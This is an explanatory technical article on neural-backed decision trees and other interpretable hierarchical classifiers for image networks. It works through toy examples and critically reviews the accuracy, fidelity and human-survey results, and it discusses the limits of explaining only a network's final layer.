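# Extending interpretable hierarchical classifiers from the final layer to the intermediate convolutional layers of image networks

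## Convolutional layers, decision trees and how the two are joined

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, truck or airliner. Neural networks do this very accurately, but nobody can read the reasons for a prediction from their millions of weights. A decision tree is much easier to follow but much less accurate on raw images. An interpretable hierarchical classifier combines the two. A network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a tree turns the numbers into a class through a series of choices, for example animal, then mammal, then dog. Researchers have been joining networks and trees since around 1990, according to a survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2022), which calls the results neural trees. In one well-known modern version, the neural-backed decision tree (*NBDT*; Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), the tree replaces only the network's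 last step. The earlier layers, which do most of the image processing, remain as opaque as before, and several groups have since tried to extend the tree, or something like it, into them.

### From pixels to a class

A toy network can illustrate the parts. It classifies 6×6 grey images as a vertical bar, a horizontal bar or a cross. Pixel values range from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink).

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter or kernel, at every position of an image. The toy network has one convolutional layer with two 3×3 filters. Filter A has the weights −1, 2, −1 in each row, and filter B is filter A rotated 90 degrees. The network places a filter over a 3×3 patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds the nine products, and moves the filter one pixel along. A filter of width k has n − k + 1 positions across an input of width n (*Dive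 into Deep Learning*, 2021), so here there are four in each direction. The resulting 4×4 grid of activations is the filter's feature map.

If an image has a vertical bar in its third column, filter A produces a feature map in which every row is −3, 6, −3, 0. The 6 occurs where the bar lies under the filter's middle column. Filter B produces only 0s, because its weights of −1, 2 and −1 sum to 0 along the bar. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative values with 0, so each row of filter A's map becomes 0, 6, 0, 0.

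Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 2×2 block, which shrinks each map to 2×2. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018) gives one formula for the output width of both convolution and pooling. A window of width k that moves s cells at a time over a map of width r, with p rings of zeros added around the edge, gives an output of width ⌊(r + 2p − k)/s + 1⌋. With r = 4, k = 2, s = 2 and p = 0, the output width is 2. Pooling loses some information about position. For example, a bar in the second column gives the same pooled map as a bar in the third.

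Eight numbers remain: z₁ to z₄ from filter A and z₅ to z₈ from filter B, each pooled map in reading order.

| Image | z₁ to z₄ (filter A) | z₅ to z₈ (filter B) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar, column 3 | 6, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Horizontal bar, row 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 0, 0 |
| Cross of the two | 4, 0, 6, 0 | 4, 6, 0, 0 |

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can affect it. For an entry of the 4×4 map, it is a 3×3 patch. For z₃, which pools four such entries, it is the 4×4 patch in the lower left of the image. Zhang and Zhu (2018) report in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* that in trained networks the region that actually drives an activation is smaller than the one calculated from filter sizes.

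Real networks stack many convolutional layers, which affects how they can be interpreted. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes how a filter in a second layer applies a separate grid of weights to each incoming feature map and adds the results. Its output therefore combines the responses of filters A and B over a larger receptive field, and a third layer would combine those outputs again.

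The fully connected layers come after pooling, and each of their outputs depends on every input. The toy network has two of these layers. The first adds up z₁ to z₄ to give h₁, the total vertical response, and z₅ to z₈ to give h₂, the total horizontal response. These two numbers are the penultimate features. The second layer is the final layer, which turns them into one score per class: h₁ − h₂ for vertical, h₂ − h₁ for horizontal and (h₁ + h₂)/2 for cross. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The vertical bar has h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 0, so its scores are 12, −12 and 6. The cross has h₁ = h₂ = 10, so its scores are 0, 0 and 10. Everything before the final layer is called the backbone.

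### Nodes, routing and hierarchies

A decision tree starts at a root node, where a test on the input decides which of two branches to follow. Each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a class. An axis-aligned node tests a single feature, such as "is z₃ greater than 3?". An oblique node tests a weighted sum: it computes w·z + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, and sends the image right if the result is at least 0 and left otherwise. (Some authors swap left and right, which changes nothing else.)

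Suppose the root of a tree for the toy network has weight 1 on z₃, weight 1 on z₆, weight 0 on the other six features, and b = −9. The three images then give

- cross: 6 + 6 − 9 = 3, so go right, to the leaf "cross";
- vertical bar: 6 + 0 − 9 = −3, so go left;
- horizontal bar: 0 + 6 − 9 = −3, so go left.

On the left branch, a second oblique node computes z₃ − z₆. The vertical bar scores 6 and goes right, to "vertical", and the horizontal bar scores −6 and goes left, to "horizontal". The root is sparse (most of its weights are 0), which keeps it readable. An axis-aligned tree would need two tests in a row, one on z₃ and one on z₆, to pick out the cross. The oblique root saves only one test here, but a network's class boundaries are seldom parallel to the feature axes, and Li and colleagues note that axis-aligned trees can then need an intractable number of rules.

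All of this is hard routing, in which each image follows one path. Soft routing sends the image down both branches and assigns a probability to each. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) sets the probability of going right to σ(β(w·x + b)), where x is the tree's input, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the choice is. With β = 1, the vertical bar goes left at the toy root with probability 0.953 and then right with probability 0.998. The product, 0.950, is the path probability of the leaf "vertical", compared with 0.047 for "cross" and 0.002 for "horizontal".

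With soft routing, the tree can recover from a wrong choice of branch near the root because the other branch keeps some probability. The output also changes smoothly with the weights, which gradient-based training requires. But averaging over all leaves makes explanations longer, because every node in the tree then contributes to every prediction. Frosst and Hinton therefore used the single most probable leaf, although averaging gave marginally better accuracy.

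The toy tree is also a hierarchical classifier, a model that organises its classes into groups and subgroups. Its "single bar" group, for example, has two members. Some hierarchical classifiers are not decision trees, because they make no branching decisions and only build the grouping into the penalty that training minimises. These rarely classify in steps, as Li and colleagues point out, and they contribute little to interpretability.

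### Where the tree meets the network

*Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) splits the network into two parts, y = M(F(x)), where x is the image, F is everything up to and including some chosen layer, and M is the rest. The chosen layer is called the cut layer, and z = F(x) is the list of its activations. If the toy network is cut after pooling, F is the convolution, ReLU and pooling, and M is the two fully connected layers. A tree T then takes z as its input.

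Such a tree explains M in terms of F's outputs but contains no information about how F computes them. The tree would be the same if F were replaced by any other function with the same eight outputs. "This is a cross because z₃ + z₆ is at least 9" sounds like a reason only because the toy filters are handmade, and anyone can check that A responds to vertical lines and B to horizontal ones. In a trained network, nobody chose the weights. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), who fit trees of this kind to trained networks in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, concede that the field has no systematic understanding of what such features encode.

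One remedy is to cut the network earlier. Hada and colleagues point out that their notation allows any cut, including the extreme case where F does nothing and the tree takes raw pixels. No earlier layers are then hidden, but the tree has to do both feature extraction and classification. Frosst and Hinton tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their convolutional network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly. A soft tree of depth 8 trained on pixels and true labels reached at most 94.45%, and a tree of the same kind that also learned from the network's predictions reached 96.76%. Learning from the network therefore closed only about half the gap, on one of the easiest image tasks. Hada and colleagues also mention ResNets as an architecture where it is unclear where to cut, because feature extraction and classification are not clearly separated.

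Given a cut, there are three ways to join a tree to a network.

The tree can imitate M. Researchers run the training images through F, record z for each, and fit T so that T(z) matches M(z). The network still makes the predictions, and the tree is used to explain them. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán fit the tree to the network's outputs. Hada and colleagues fit it to the true labels, which are nearly the same as the outputs in their case because their networks make almost no errors on the training set.

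The tree can replace M. The classifier is then y = T(F(x)), and the path to a leaf produces the prediction instead of explaining one made by M. Neural-backed decision trees do this with the network cut at the penultimate features, so M is just the final layer. The same fitted tree can also serve both purposes, as when Frosst and Hinton trained a tree by imitation and then used it as the classifier. As a replacement, a tree only has to be accurate and no longer has to describe another model correctly.

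Researchers can also train the tree as part of F by building branches into the convolutional layers, so that different images pass through different filters. *DecisioNet* (2022) describes such networks as collections of sub-networks, with routing nodes that select which ones to run. Its aim is to reduce the computation an existing network needs, and the readable structure is more or less a by-product. Training is harder here than in the first two cases. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán explain that they cannot train their hard tree and F together because the tree's output is constant except where an image switches branches, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives no signal for adjusting the filters. Soft routing avoids that problem. However, each branch still contains ordinary convolutional layers.

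### Accuracy, fidelity and agreement under ablation

Accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity, in the definition Li and colleagues use, is the share of test images that the tree and the network assign to the same class, whether or not that class is correct. Ablation means setting an internal activation to zero to see how the output changes. Agreement under ablation is the share of images that the tree and the network still assign to the same class after the same activations are set to zero in both.

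The toy tree and the toy network come apart on all of these. Here are ten images, with the outputs before and after zeroing z₆:

| Images | True class | Network | Tree | Network, z₆ = 0 | Tree, z₆ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 vertical bars, column 2 or 3 | vertical | vertical | vertical | vertical | vertical |
| 3 horizontal bars, row 2 or 3 | horizontal | horizontal | horizontal | horizontal | vertical |
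| 1 cross | cross | cross | cross | cross | vertical |
| 2 crosses with a very faint horizontal stroke | cross | vertical | vertical | vertical | vertical |
| 1 horizontal bar, row 5 | horizontal | horizontal | vertical | horizontal | vertical |

The network is right on 8 images and the tree on 7. Fidelity is 9 out of 10, higher than either model's accuracy, because both make the same mistake on the faint crosses. With z₆ set to zero, agreement falls to 5 out of 10. The network adds z₅ and z₆, so it can still detect a horizontal stroke when one of them is zero. The tree has no weight on z₅, so without z₆ it classifies every image as "vertical". On most images the two models reach the same answer through different computations, which fidelity alone does not show. The result also depends on which activation is set to zero. Zeroing z₈ instead leaves agreement at 9 out of 10.

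The gap between fidelity and accuracy also appears in real data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits a linear model to imitate a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. The linear model's fidelity score was about 0.65 on both ordinary test data and a high-income subset, but its prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's on the ordinary data and 0.086 lower on the subset. Although this is regression on tabular data rather than image classification, fidelity in both cases measures how closely one model matches another, whose own accuracy can change from one dataset to the next.

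Ablation tests more than fidelity does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model used to answer chosen questions about a network. It separates observational questions from interventional ones, such as what the network would output if someone set an activation to a given value. Fidelity covers only observational questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which is about language models, adds a level above both, mechanistic agreement, which requires access to the models' internals.

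The interventional test matters a good deal for a tree that imitates a network. Li and colleagues object that a tree fitted after the network is trained cannot explain how the network reaches its decisions, partly because quite different models can be about equally accurate. Hada and colleagues accept a version of this criticism, that one is interpreting the tree rather than the network. In response, they used the tree to choose which features to zero, then zeroed them in the network itself. For most training and test images, the network's output changed as the tree predicted, which is decent evidence that their trees depend on the same features as the network.

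## Replacing the final layer with a decision tree

To build a neural-backed decision tree, Wan and colleagues compute every node from weights that the network's final layer already holds.

A decision tree can replace the final layer because that layer is already a tree, though a trivial one. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) point out in *Making decision trees accurate again* that it amounts to a root with one leaf per class. Each leaf holds that class's weight vector, and the image goes to the leaf whose vector has the largest inner product with the penultimate features. A neural-backed tree adds nodes between the root and the leaves.

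### Building the tree

The final layer has one weight vector wₖ for each class k. Wan and colleagues divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters, and then run agglomerative clustering. The clustering starts with every class as its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group remains. The merges form a binary tree, called the induced hierarchy, in which classes with similar weight vectors are close together.

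Every node then needs a weight vector of its own. A leaf keeps the vector of its class, nₖ = wₖ. An inner node i takes the average over L(i), the set of leaves below it:

nᵢ = (1/|L(i)|) Σ wₖ, summed over all k in L(i).

For an image with penultimate features x, node i sends the image to its child j with probability

p(j | i) = exp(nⱼ·x) / Σₘ exp(nₘ·x),

where m runs over the children of i. This formula is called the softmax. With two children it reduces to σ(d·x), where d is the difference between the children's weight vectors, so each node is an oblique node with soft routing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) classes this as similarity-based routing, because the image tends towards the child whose vector its features most resemble.

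These values multiply along each path as in any soft tree, and the tree predicts the class whose leaf has the largest path probability.

The inner product of x with an average of vectors equals the average of the separate inner products, so nᵢ·x is the mean of the network's scores for the classes below node i. Wan and colleagues therefore run the tree from the class scores without using x again. For example, a node labelled "animal or vehicle" compares the average animal score with the average vehicle score.

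### A four-class example

Suppose a final layer has four features and four classes, and a photo of a dog in the back of a van has the features x = (1, 1.1, 2, 0.1).

| Class | Weight vector | Score for the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4.0 |
| Cat | (2, 0, −1, 0) | 0.0 |
| Truck | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2.3 |
| Car | (0, 2, 0, −1) | 2.1 |

The cosine similarity between dog and cat is 0.6, as it is between truck and car, and it is 0 between any animal and any vehicle. The clustering therefore merges dog with cat and truck with car. The average vectors are (2, 0, 0, 0) for the animal node and (0, 2, 0, 0) for the vehicle node. For the photo,

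- the root compares 2.0 for animal with 2.2 for vehicle, which gives 0.450 and 0.550;
- the animal node gives dog 0.982 and cat 0.018;
- the vehicle node gives truck 0.550 and car 0.450.

Hard routing goes to vehicle and then to truck, which is wrong. Soft routing predicts dog, which has the highest path probability at 0.442, compared with 0.302 for truck, 0.248 for car and 0.008 for cat. The root was close to undecided, so the near-certain choice of dog over cat outweighed it.

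This works only while the root is uncertain. If the second feature rises from 1.1 to 1.5, the root gives vehicle a probability of 0.731, and the tree predicts truck (0.402) over dog (0.264). The final layer would still predict dog, with a score of 4.0 against 3.1 for truck. The tree averages the high dog score with the low cat score before its first decision, so it can predict a different class from the final layer even though both use the same weights.

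### Training with the tree in mind

Ordinary training raises the score of the correct class above the others. It doesn't require the average animal score to be higher than the average vehicle score on a picture of a dog. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network with an additional term, the tree supervision loss:

L = βₜ · CE(network) + ωₜ · CE(tree).

CE is cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The network term takes that probability from an ordinary softmax over all classes, and the tree term takes it from the path probabilities. The index t counts passes through the training data. The tree's weight ωₜ starts at 0 because the leaf vectors are meaningless early on, and an early tree loss slows learning. It grows linearly to 0.5 or 5, depending on the dataset, while βₜ falls linearly. (In their appendix the authors give weights of 1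 and 10 instead, so it is unclear which values they used.)

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities along a path into a sum. For the photo of the dog, the tree loss is −ln 0.442 = 0.816. The root contributes 0.798 of this, and the choice between dog and cat contributes only 0.018. Training on this photo therefore mainly corrects the decision at the root, where the mistake was.

For an image with one correct class, the loss Wan and colleagues propose adds up the same terms along the same path as hierarchical softmax, an older method with a separate cross-entropy at each node. The only difference in the published formulas is that hierarchical softmax divides the sum by the number of inner nodes. The formulas therefore don't support Wan and colleagues' claim that their loss puts more emphasis on decisions near the root. Yet with a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos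 in 100 classes, they report 77.09% accuracy for their loss and 74.09% for hierarchical softmax. The difference must come from something else, and the schedule for the loss's weight is a good candidate, since their loss reached only 74.92% with a constant weight.

### Accuracy, and which network the tree describes

Wan and colleagues tested several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (10 and 100 classes), TinyImageNet (200) and ImageNet (1,000). The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Tree, ordinary training" means a tree built from a network trained without the tree loss, and the last column gives the accuracy of the retrained network with its usual final layer instead of the tree.

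| Network and dataset | Original network | Tree, ordinary training | Tree, tree loss | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.97 | 94.38 | 94.82 | – |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 75.92 | 61.93 | 77.09 | 76.96 |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 64.13 | 45.51 | 64.23 | 66.55 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.09 | – | 82.97 | 82.87 |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 67.65 | – | 67.72 | 68.51 |
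| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 77.23 | – | 76.60 | – |

With the extra loss, the tree's accuracy stays within about a point of the original network's or slightly exceeds it. Without the extra loss, accuracy falls by 14 points on CIFAR-100 and nearly 19 on TinyImageNet. The paper gives single figures with no spread across training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. For ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, the paper gives 64.23% in one place and 63.77% in another.

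That loss of accuracy limits how well the tree explains the original network. On CIFAR-100 the network classifies 75.92% of the test images correctly and its own tree 61.93%, so the two can agree on at most 86% of images. The accurate tree belongs to a different network, which Wan and colleagues retrained from scratch where they could and fine-tuned otherwise. With retraining from scratch, the grouping of the classes comes from one network's weights and the node vectors from another's. Someone who wants to use the accurate tree to understand a classifier already in use would first have to replace that classifier with the new network.

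The retrained network and its tree aren't identical either. On TinyImageNet, the network is 2.3 points more accurate with its usual final layer than with the tree, so the two disagree on at least 2.3% of images. Wan and colleagues compare the accuracies but don't count how often the two agree.

Soft routing accounts for part of the accuracy. With hard routing, accuracy falls from 77.09% to 74.29% for the retrained ResNet18 tree on CIFAR-100, and from 67.72% to 64.39% for the WideResNet tree on TinyImageNet. But soft routing complicates the explanation a little, because the path shown to the user leads to the winning leaf and can include a step where the other branch had the higher probability, as in the example of the dog in the van.

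Wan and colleagues also claim a lead of about 15 points over earlier tree-based methods on ImageNet, but most of that lead comes from using a stronger backbone. The strongest competitor reached 61.29% with AlexNet, an old network that scores 56.55% on its own. The neural-backed tree scored 61.26% with ResNet18 and reached 76.60% only with the much stronger EfficientNet.

### The choice of hierarchy

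The usual alternative to clustering the weights is WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Wan and colleagues object that WordNet groups things by meaning rather than appearance. For example, it places birds nearer to cats than to planes, although birds and planes are both photographed against the sky. With ResNet18, the hierarchy induced from the weights was more accurate than the WordNet tree, reaching 77.09% compared with 74.08% on CIFAR-100, and 64.23% compared with 60.26% on TinyImageNet. The bird example is a poor one, though, because the tree from their most accurate CIFAR-10 network also separates all the animals, including birds, from all the vehicles.

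They also tried growing hierarchies from data using information gain, a standard decision-tree criterion for picking the test that most reduces uncertainty about the class. Accuracy was 64.45% on CIFAR-100 and 52.09% on TinyImageNet, which they attribute to overfitting. But their main results list the same two figures for a plain decision tree on ResNet18 features. They therefore seem to have changed the decision rule along with the hierarchy, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap in accuracy.

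Later results on WordNet are mixed. *Coarse-to-Fine* (2026), a paper on image compression, groups the ImageNet classes by cutting WordNet at a fixed depth, which gives groups of extremely uneven size. Clustering the class names with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, gives balanced groups. *HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) uses class hierarchies to train another kind of network on CIFAR-100. Its results with WordNet (71.01%) and clustered final-layer weights (70.76%) are too close to separate, and its result with clustered word embeddings is lower (69.59%).

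*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) tests trees that score an image on named concepts, such as fur texture, at each node. On CIFAR-100, the trees reached 72.16% accuracy with a hierarchy clustered from CLIP's image features, 71.13% with one clustered from final-layer weights and 69.97% with random groups. On CIFAR-10, the random hierarchy was only 0.18 points behind the one from weights. A tree with arbitrary groups can classify almost as well as one with sensible groups, so accuracy is weak evidence that the groups are meaningful. The gap was larger on a set of 200 bird species, where accuracy was 66.24% with the hierarchy from weights and 60.44% with random groups.

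### Naming the nodes

Clustering produces groups without names, so Wan and colleagues name each node by looking up all the classes below it in WordNet and taking the most specific term that covers them. For example, dog and cat share the ancestors mammal, animal and living thing, so their parent node is named "mammal".

This fails when the classes share something that isn't a kind of object. Pencils and wires are both cylindrical, and fish and boats are both found in water, but WordNet has no suitable ancestor for either pair. Such nodes are common in the larger trees. Every node of a CIFAR-10 tree gets a name, but only some nodes of an ImageNet tree do, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. The groups can also be odd. A weaker network, ResNet10, grouped frog, cat and airplane. From this, Wan and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks give more interpretable trees, but they compared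 only two networks.

A node's name is a hypothesis about what the node responds to, and Wan and colleagues tested such names with classes absent from the training data. If the root of a CIFAR-10 tree really separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants to the animal side. The root sent roughly 80 to 95% of images of unseen animals and vehicles from CIFAR-100 to the expected side.

Pictures that fit neither name show more about which features the tree uses. The tree sent 88% of seashore photos, which contained no vehicles, to a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly to the leaf "ship". It also classified 90% of teddy bears as animals, most often as dogs. Each node is named after the classes below it, but the tree may be sending images there because of features such as water or fur.

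Wan and colleagues also use unseen classes to argue that the tree learns general categories better than an ordinary network. They measured how often a node sent TinyImageNet images to the correct side, and how often an ordinary ResNet18 predicted a class from the correct group. At the node separating animals from vehicles, the tree scored 74.79% and the network 66.08%. The largest gap, 67.78% against 51.37%, was at the node separating carnivores from ungulates (hoofed animals). That comparison favours the tree, because the node has only two possible answers while the network can also predict an unrelated class such as frog or ship. The comparison for animals and vehicles doesn't have this problem, because every CIFAR-10 class is one or the other.

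The tree can help find ambiguous images even if its nodes have no names. If a path has one very uncertain decision among several confident ones, the image may fit two classes equally well. When ImageNet images were ranked by this contrast, about half of the top examples shown in the paper contained two objects that could each justify a label. Ranking images by the ordinary network's uncertainty over its top two classes found fewer such cases.

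### Tests with human participants

Wan and colleagues define a model as interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. They tested this with surveys using CIFAR-10 that compared tree explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction.

In the main survey, each participant saw three images and had to identify the one that the model had misclassified. The explanation was either a saliency map with class probabilities or the tree's decisions, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)", without the final class. Participants identified the misclassified image in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with saliency maps.

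The ratio of nearly three to one mostly reflects how poorly participants did with saliency maps. Guessing would find the error in about 200 of 600 responses. Participants with the tree explanations found it in about 37 more than that, while those with saliency maps found it in only 87. Wan and colleagues explain that saliency maps usually highlight the main object whether or not the prediction is right. If that were the only reason, participants would have found the error about 200 times, so something about the maps or the survey must have steered them away from the right answer.

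The survey's design also put the tree at a disadvantage. About 37% of the tree's errors occur at the last choice, between two leaves, which the survey did not show to participants. If the survey images had the same proportion, participants who recognised every visible error and guessed at the rest would have given about 450 correct answers out of 600, still far more than the actual 237.

Another survey used images so blurred that people without help classified only 163 of 600 correctly. Participants then saw two predictions for each image, one from the tree with its decisions and one from the ordinary network with a saliency map. The two predictions always differed. Each was right in 30% of cases, and both were wrong in the other 40%. With this help, participants answered 255 of 600 correctly. They followed the tree 312 times and the network 167 times. Wan and colleagues present this as greater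 trust in the tree, but the extra trust was misplaced because the tree was right no more often than the network.

People were also asked directly which explanation they trusted more on images where both models made the same prediction. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree's explanation, and 73.5% did when the shared prediction was wrong. Because the preference was stronger for wrong predictions, it is doubtful that the tree's explanations help people spot mistakes, although the tree did help a little in the main survey.

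### Later work

Wang and Paschke provide a nearly independent check on the accuracy results. They kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a tree on its output. In one variant they removed the named concepts, which left roughly a neural-backed tree. It scored 94.67% on CIFAR-10 and 72.14% on the bird species, compared with 94.75% and 72.40% for an ordinary linear layer on the same features. So a tree can replace a final layer with almost no loss of accuracy, here without retraining the backbone. This is probably because each node learns its own weights instead of averaging those of the leaves, though CLIP's features may also be easier to separate than ResNet18's. If the same holds for ordinary classifiers, a tree could use an existing network's features as they are.

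In the full version, accuracy falls to 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 65.79% on the bird dataset, and the concepts account for more of the loss than the tree does. A language model names each node from the list of classes below it, which avoids the gaps in WordNet, but the name is still a guess. Like the original neural-backed trees, this tree uses only the final output of the layers before it.

Yao and colleagues extend the induced hierarchy to the convolutional layers, but they use it for training and not as a classifier. They build on the Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer separately instead of sending an error signal back through the whole network. Each of their 17 convolutional layers assigns some of its feature maps to each class and scores the class by the average activation of those maps. Early layers only have to distinguish the hierarchy's broad groups, and later layers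 distinguish smaller ones, down to single classes. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.65% to 61.61% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 88.80% to 88.20%.

One can then measure which groups each layer is able to tell apart, which isn't possible with a tree on the final layer. But the network averages the class scores of several layers instead of making branching decisions, and the method doesn't explain how the filters separate the groups. The training method also lowers accuracy. With further improvements, the system reached 70.09% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.72% for a conventionally trained network of the same size.

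Some recent trees don't use a network's internal features. In *MYOPIA* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, each inner node is a question, and the model's answer determines the next one. The model receives each question in a separate call with the full image, so a path with five inner nodes takes five calls. Each answer selects only one branch, so a wrong answer at the root can't be undone. Among recent hybrids that use internal features, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán go further back towards the image by examining the receptive fields of the neurons their tree selects.

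## What a final-layer tree leaves unexplained

Suppose a neural-backed tree sends a photo of a dog on a lawn to "animal" with a probability of 0.95. The user can see which group of classes the tree chose, but not whether the choice depended on the dog's fur, its pose or the grass behind it.

### From a node back to the image

The root's decision between animal and vehicle depends only on d·x, where x is the vector of penultimate-layer features and d is the animal node's weight vector minus the vehicle node's. "Animal or vehicle" is therefore a name for d, a direction in feature space. The name comes from WordNet, so someone could assign it without looking at any image or any layer of the backbone.

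Since d·x = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …, a user can calculate each feature's contribution and might find that, say, feature 212 contributes the most. The user then needs to know what makes feature 212 large, which the tree doesn't explain because it takes x as given.

In ResNets, pooling discards information about where features appear before the tree receives them. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that introduced them, ends its CIFAR-10 networks with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet18, each of the last 512 maps is a 4×4 grid. If a map has the value 2 in four cells and 0 in the other twelve, the tree receives the mean, 0.5, whether the four cells lie over the dog or the lawn.

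Wan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces their nodes to split on foreground objects, and that a node might separate "underwater" from "on land". In their test, most unseen animals and vehicles went to the expected side, but a name other than "animal or vehicle" may fit the results nearly as well. Photos of wild animals usually include vegetation or soil, and photos of vehicles usually include roads or tracks, so a split between natural and artificial surroundings would send many of the images the same way. Only images that the two splits would send different ways can show which name fits better. The seashore photos were such images, and the tree sent them to a group of vehicles based on their surroundings.

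### How much of the network the tree covers

The final layer has very few of the parameters in a ten-class ResNet18. It has 512 weights and one bias per class, or 5,130 parameters. *Efficient ResNets* (Thakur, Chauhan and Gupta, 2023) puts the whole network at more than 11 million. Adding up the layers listed in *Neural Network Compression for Noisy Storage Devices* (2021), with the usual shortcut and normalisation layers, gives a total of 11,173,962.

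VGG-16, an older network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, instead ends in three fully connected layers, which hold most of its parameters. The table's parameter counts come from *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024), and its multiplications per image come from *PASCAL* (2025). *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) confirms the VGG-16 parameter total against a downloaded copy of the network. The multiplications for ResNet18 follow from its layer sizes.

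| Part of the network | Parameters | Share | Multiplications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, final layer | 5,130 | 0.05% | 5,120 | 0.001% |
| ResNet18, whole network | 11,173,962 | 100% | 555,422,720 | 100% |
| VGG-16, final layer | 4,097,000 | 3.0% | 4,096,000 | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, all three fully connected layers | 123,642,856 | 89.4% | 123,633,664 | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, whole network | 138,357,544 | 100% | 15,470,264,320 | 100% |

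The two shares differ so much in VGG-16 because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times. The first convolutional layer has only 1,792 parameters, but the network applies its filters at 224 × 224 positions, which takes 86.7 million multiplications. The first fully connected layer has 102.8 million parameters and uses each weight once, so it needs only slightly more arithmetic.

Replacing all three fully connected layers of VGG-16 with a tree would remove 89% of the network's parameters, but more than 99% of the arithmetic would still take place before the tree. The arithmetic gives a better idea than the parameter count of where the network processes the image, though neither measures how hard the remaining layers are to understand.

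### The same network with a different hierarchy

Two networks can give identical scores on every image and still have different induced hierarchies, as an example with two features and three classes shows. So we can't conclude that a network treats dog and cat alike just because they share a node.

| Class | Weights | Weights after rescaling | Score for the same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 4.2 |
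| 2 | (2, −1) | (4, −1) | 3.8 |
| 3 | (0.5, 2) | (1, 2) | 1.4 |

With the original weights, the cosine similarity is 0.65 between classes 1 and 3 and 0.60 between classes 1 and 2, so clustering merges 1 and 3 first. Suppose we halve feature 1 for every image and double its weight in every class. An image with the features (2, 0.2) then has the features (1, 0.2), and all its scores stay the same. The similarity between classes 1 and 3 is still 0.65, but the similarity between classes 1 and 2 rises to 0.88, so clustering now merges 1 and 2 first.

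The two trees can also predict different classes, because each node averages the scores of the classes below it. For the image in the table, the tree that pairs 1 with 3 compares their average score of 2.8 with 3.8 for class 2, and predicts class 2 with probability 0.731. The tree that pairs 1 with 2 compares their average score of 4.0 with 1.4 for class 3 at the root, and predicts class 1 with probability 0.557. The ordinary final layer predicts class 1 in both networks.

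A network with ReLUs can absorb this rescaling without an extra layer, since ReLU(αt) = α·ReLU(t) for every α > 0. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) describes a single neuron with input z, incoming weights u and outgoing weight v. Its output v·max(0, u·z) stays the same if u becomes λu and v becomes v/λ, for λ > 0. If the neuron has a bias, the rule in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) multiplies it by the same factor as the incoming weights. So to halve feature 1 without changing the network's output, one halves the weights and bias of the filter that produces it and doubles the feature's weights in the final layer. This also works with average pooling, because halving a map halves its mean.

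*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends the rescaling symmetry to networks with pooling and skip connections, such as ResNets. A skip connection adds an earlier feature map to a later one, so rescaling one map requires rescaling the other and compensating in every other layer that takes the earlier map as input.

This derivation proves that a network's outputs don't determine its induced hierarchy, but it doesn't show how much ordinarily trained networks differ in this way.

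The closest published result concerns matrix factorisation, in which a model approximates a table of numbers by dot products of learned vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the cosine similarities between such vectors can be arbitrary even when the dot products are unique. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes this to training that leaves the angles unconstrained, and argues that requiring the vectors to have unit length removes the arbitrariness. An ordinary final layer has no such constraint. Wan and colleagues scale the class vectors to unit length only after training, when the scale of each feature has already affected the vectors' directions.

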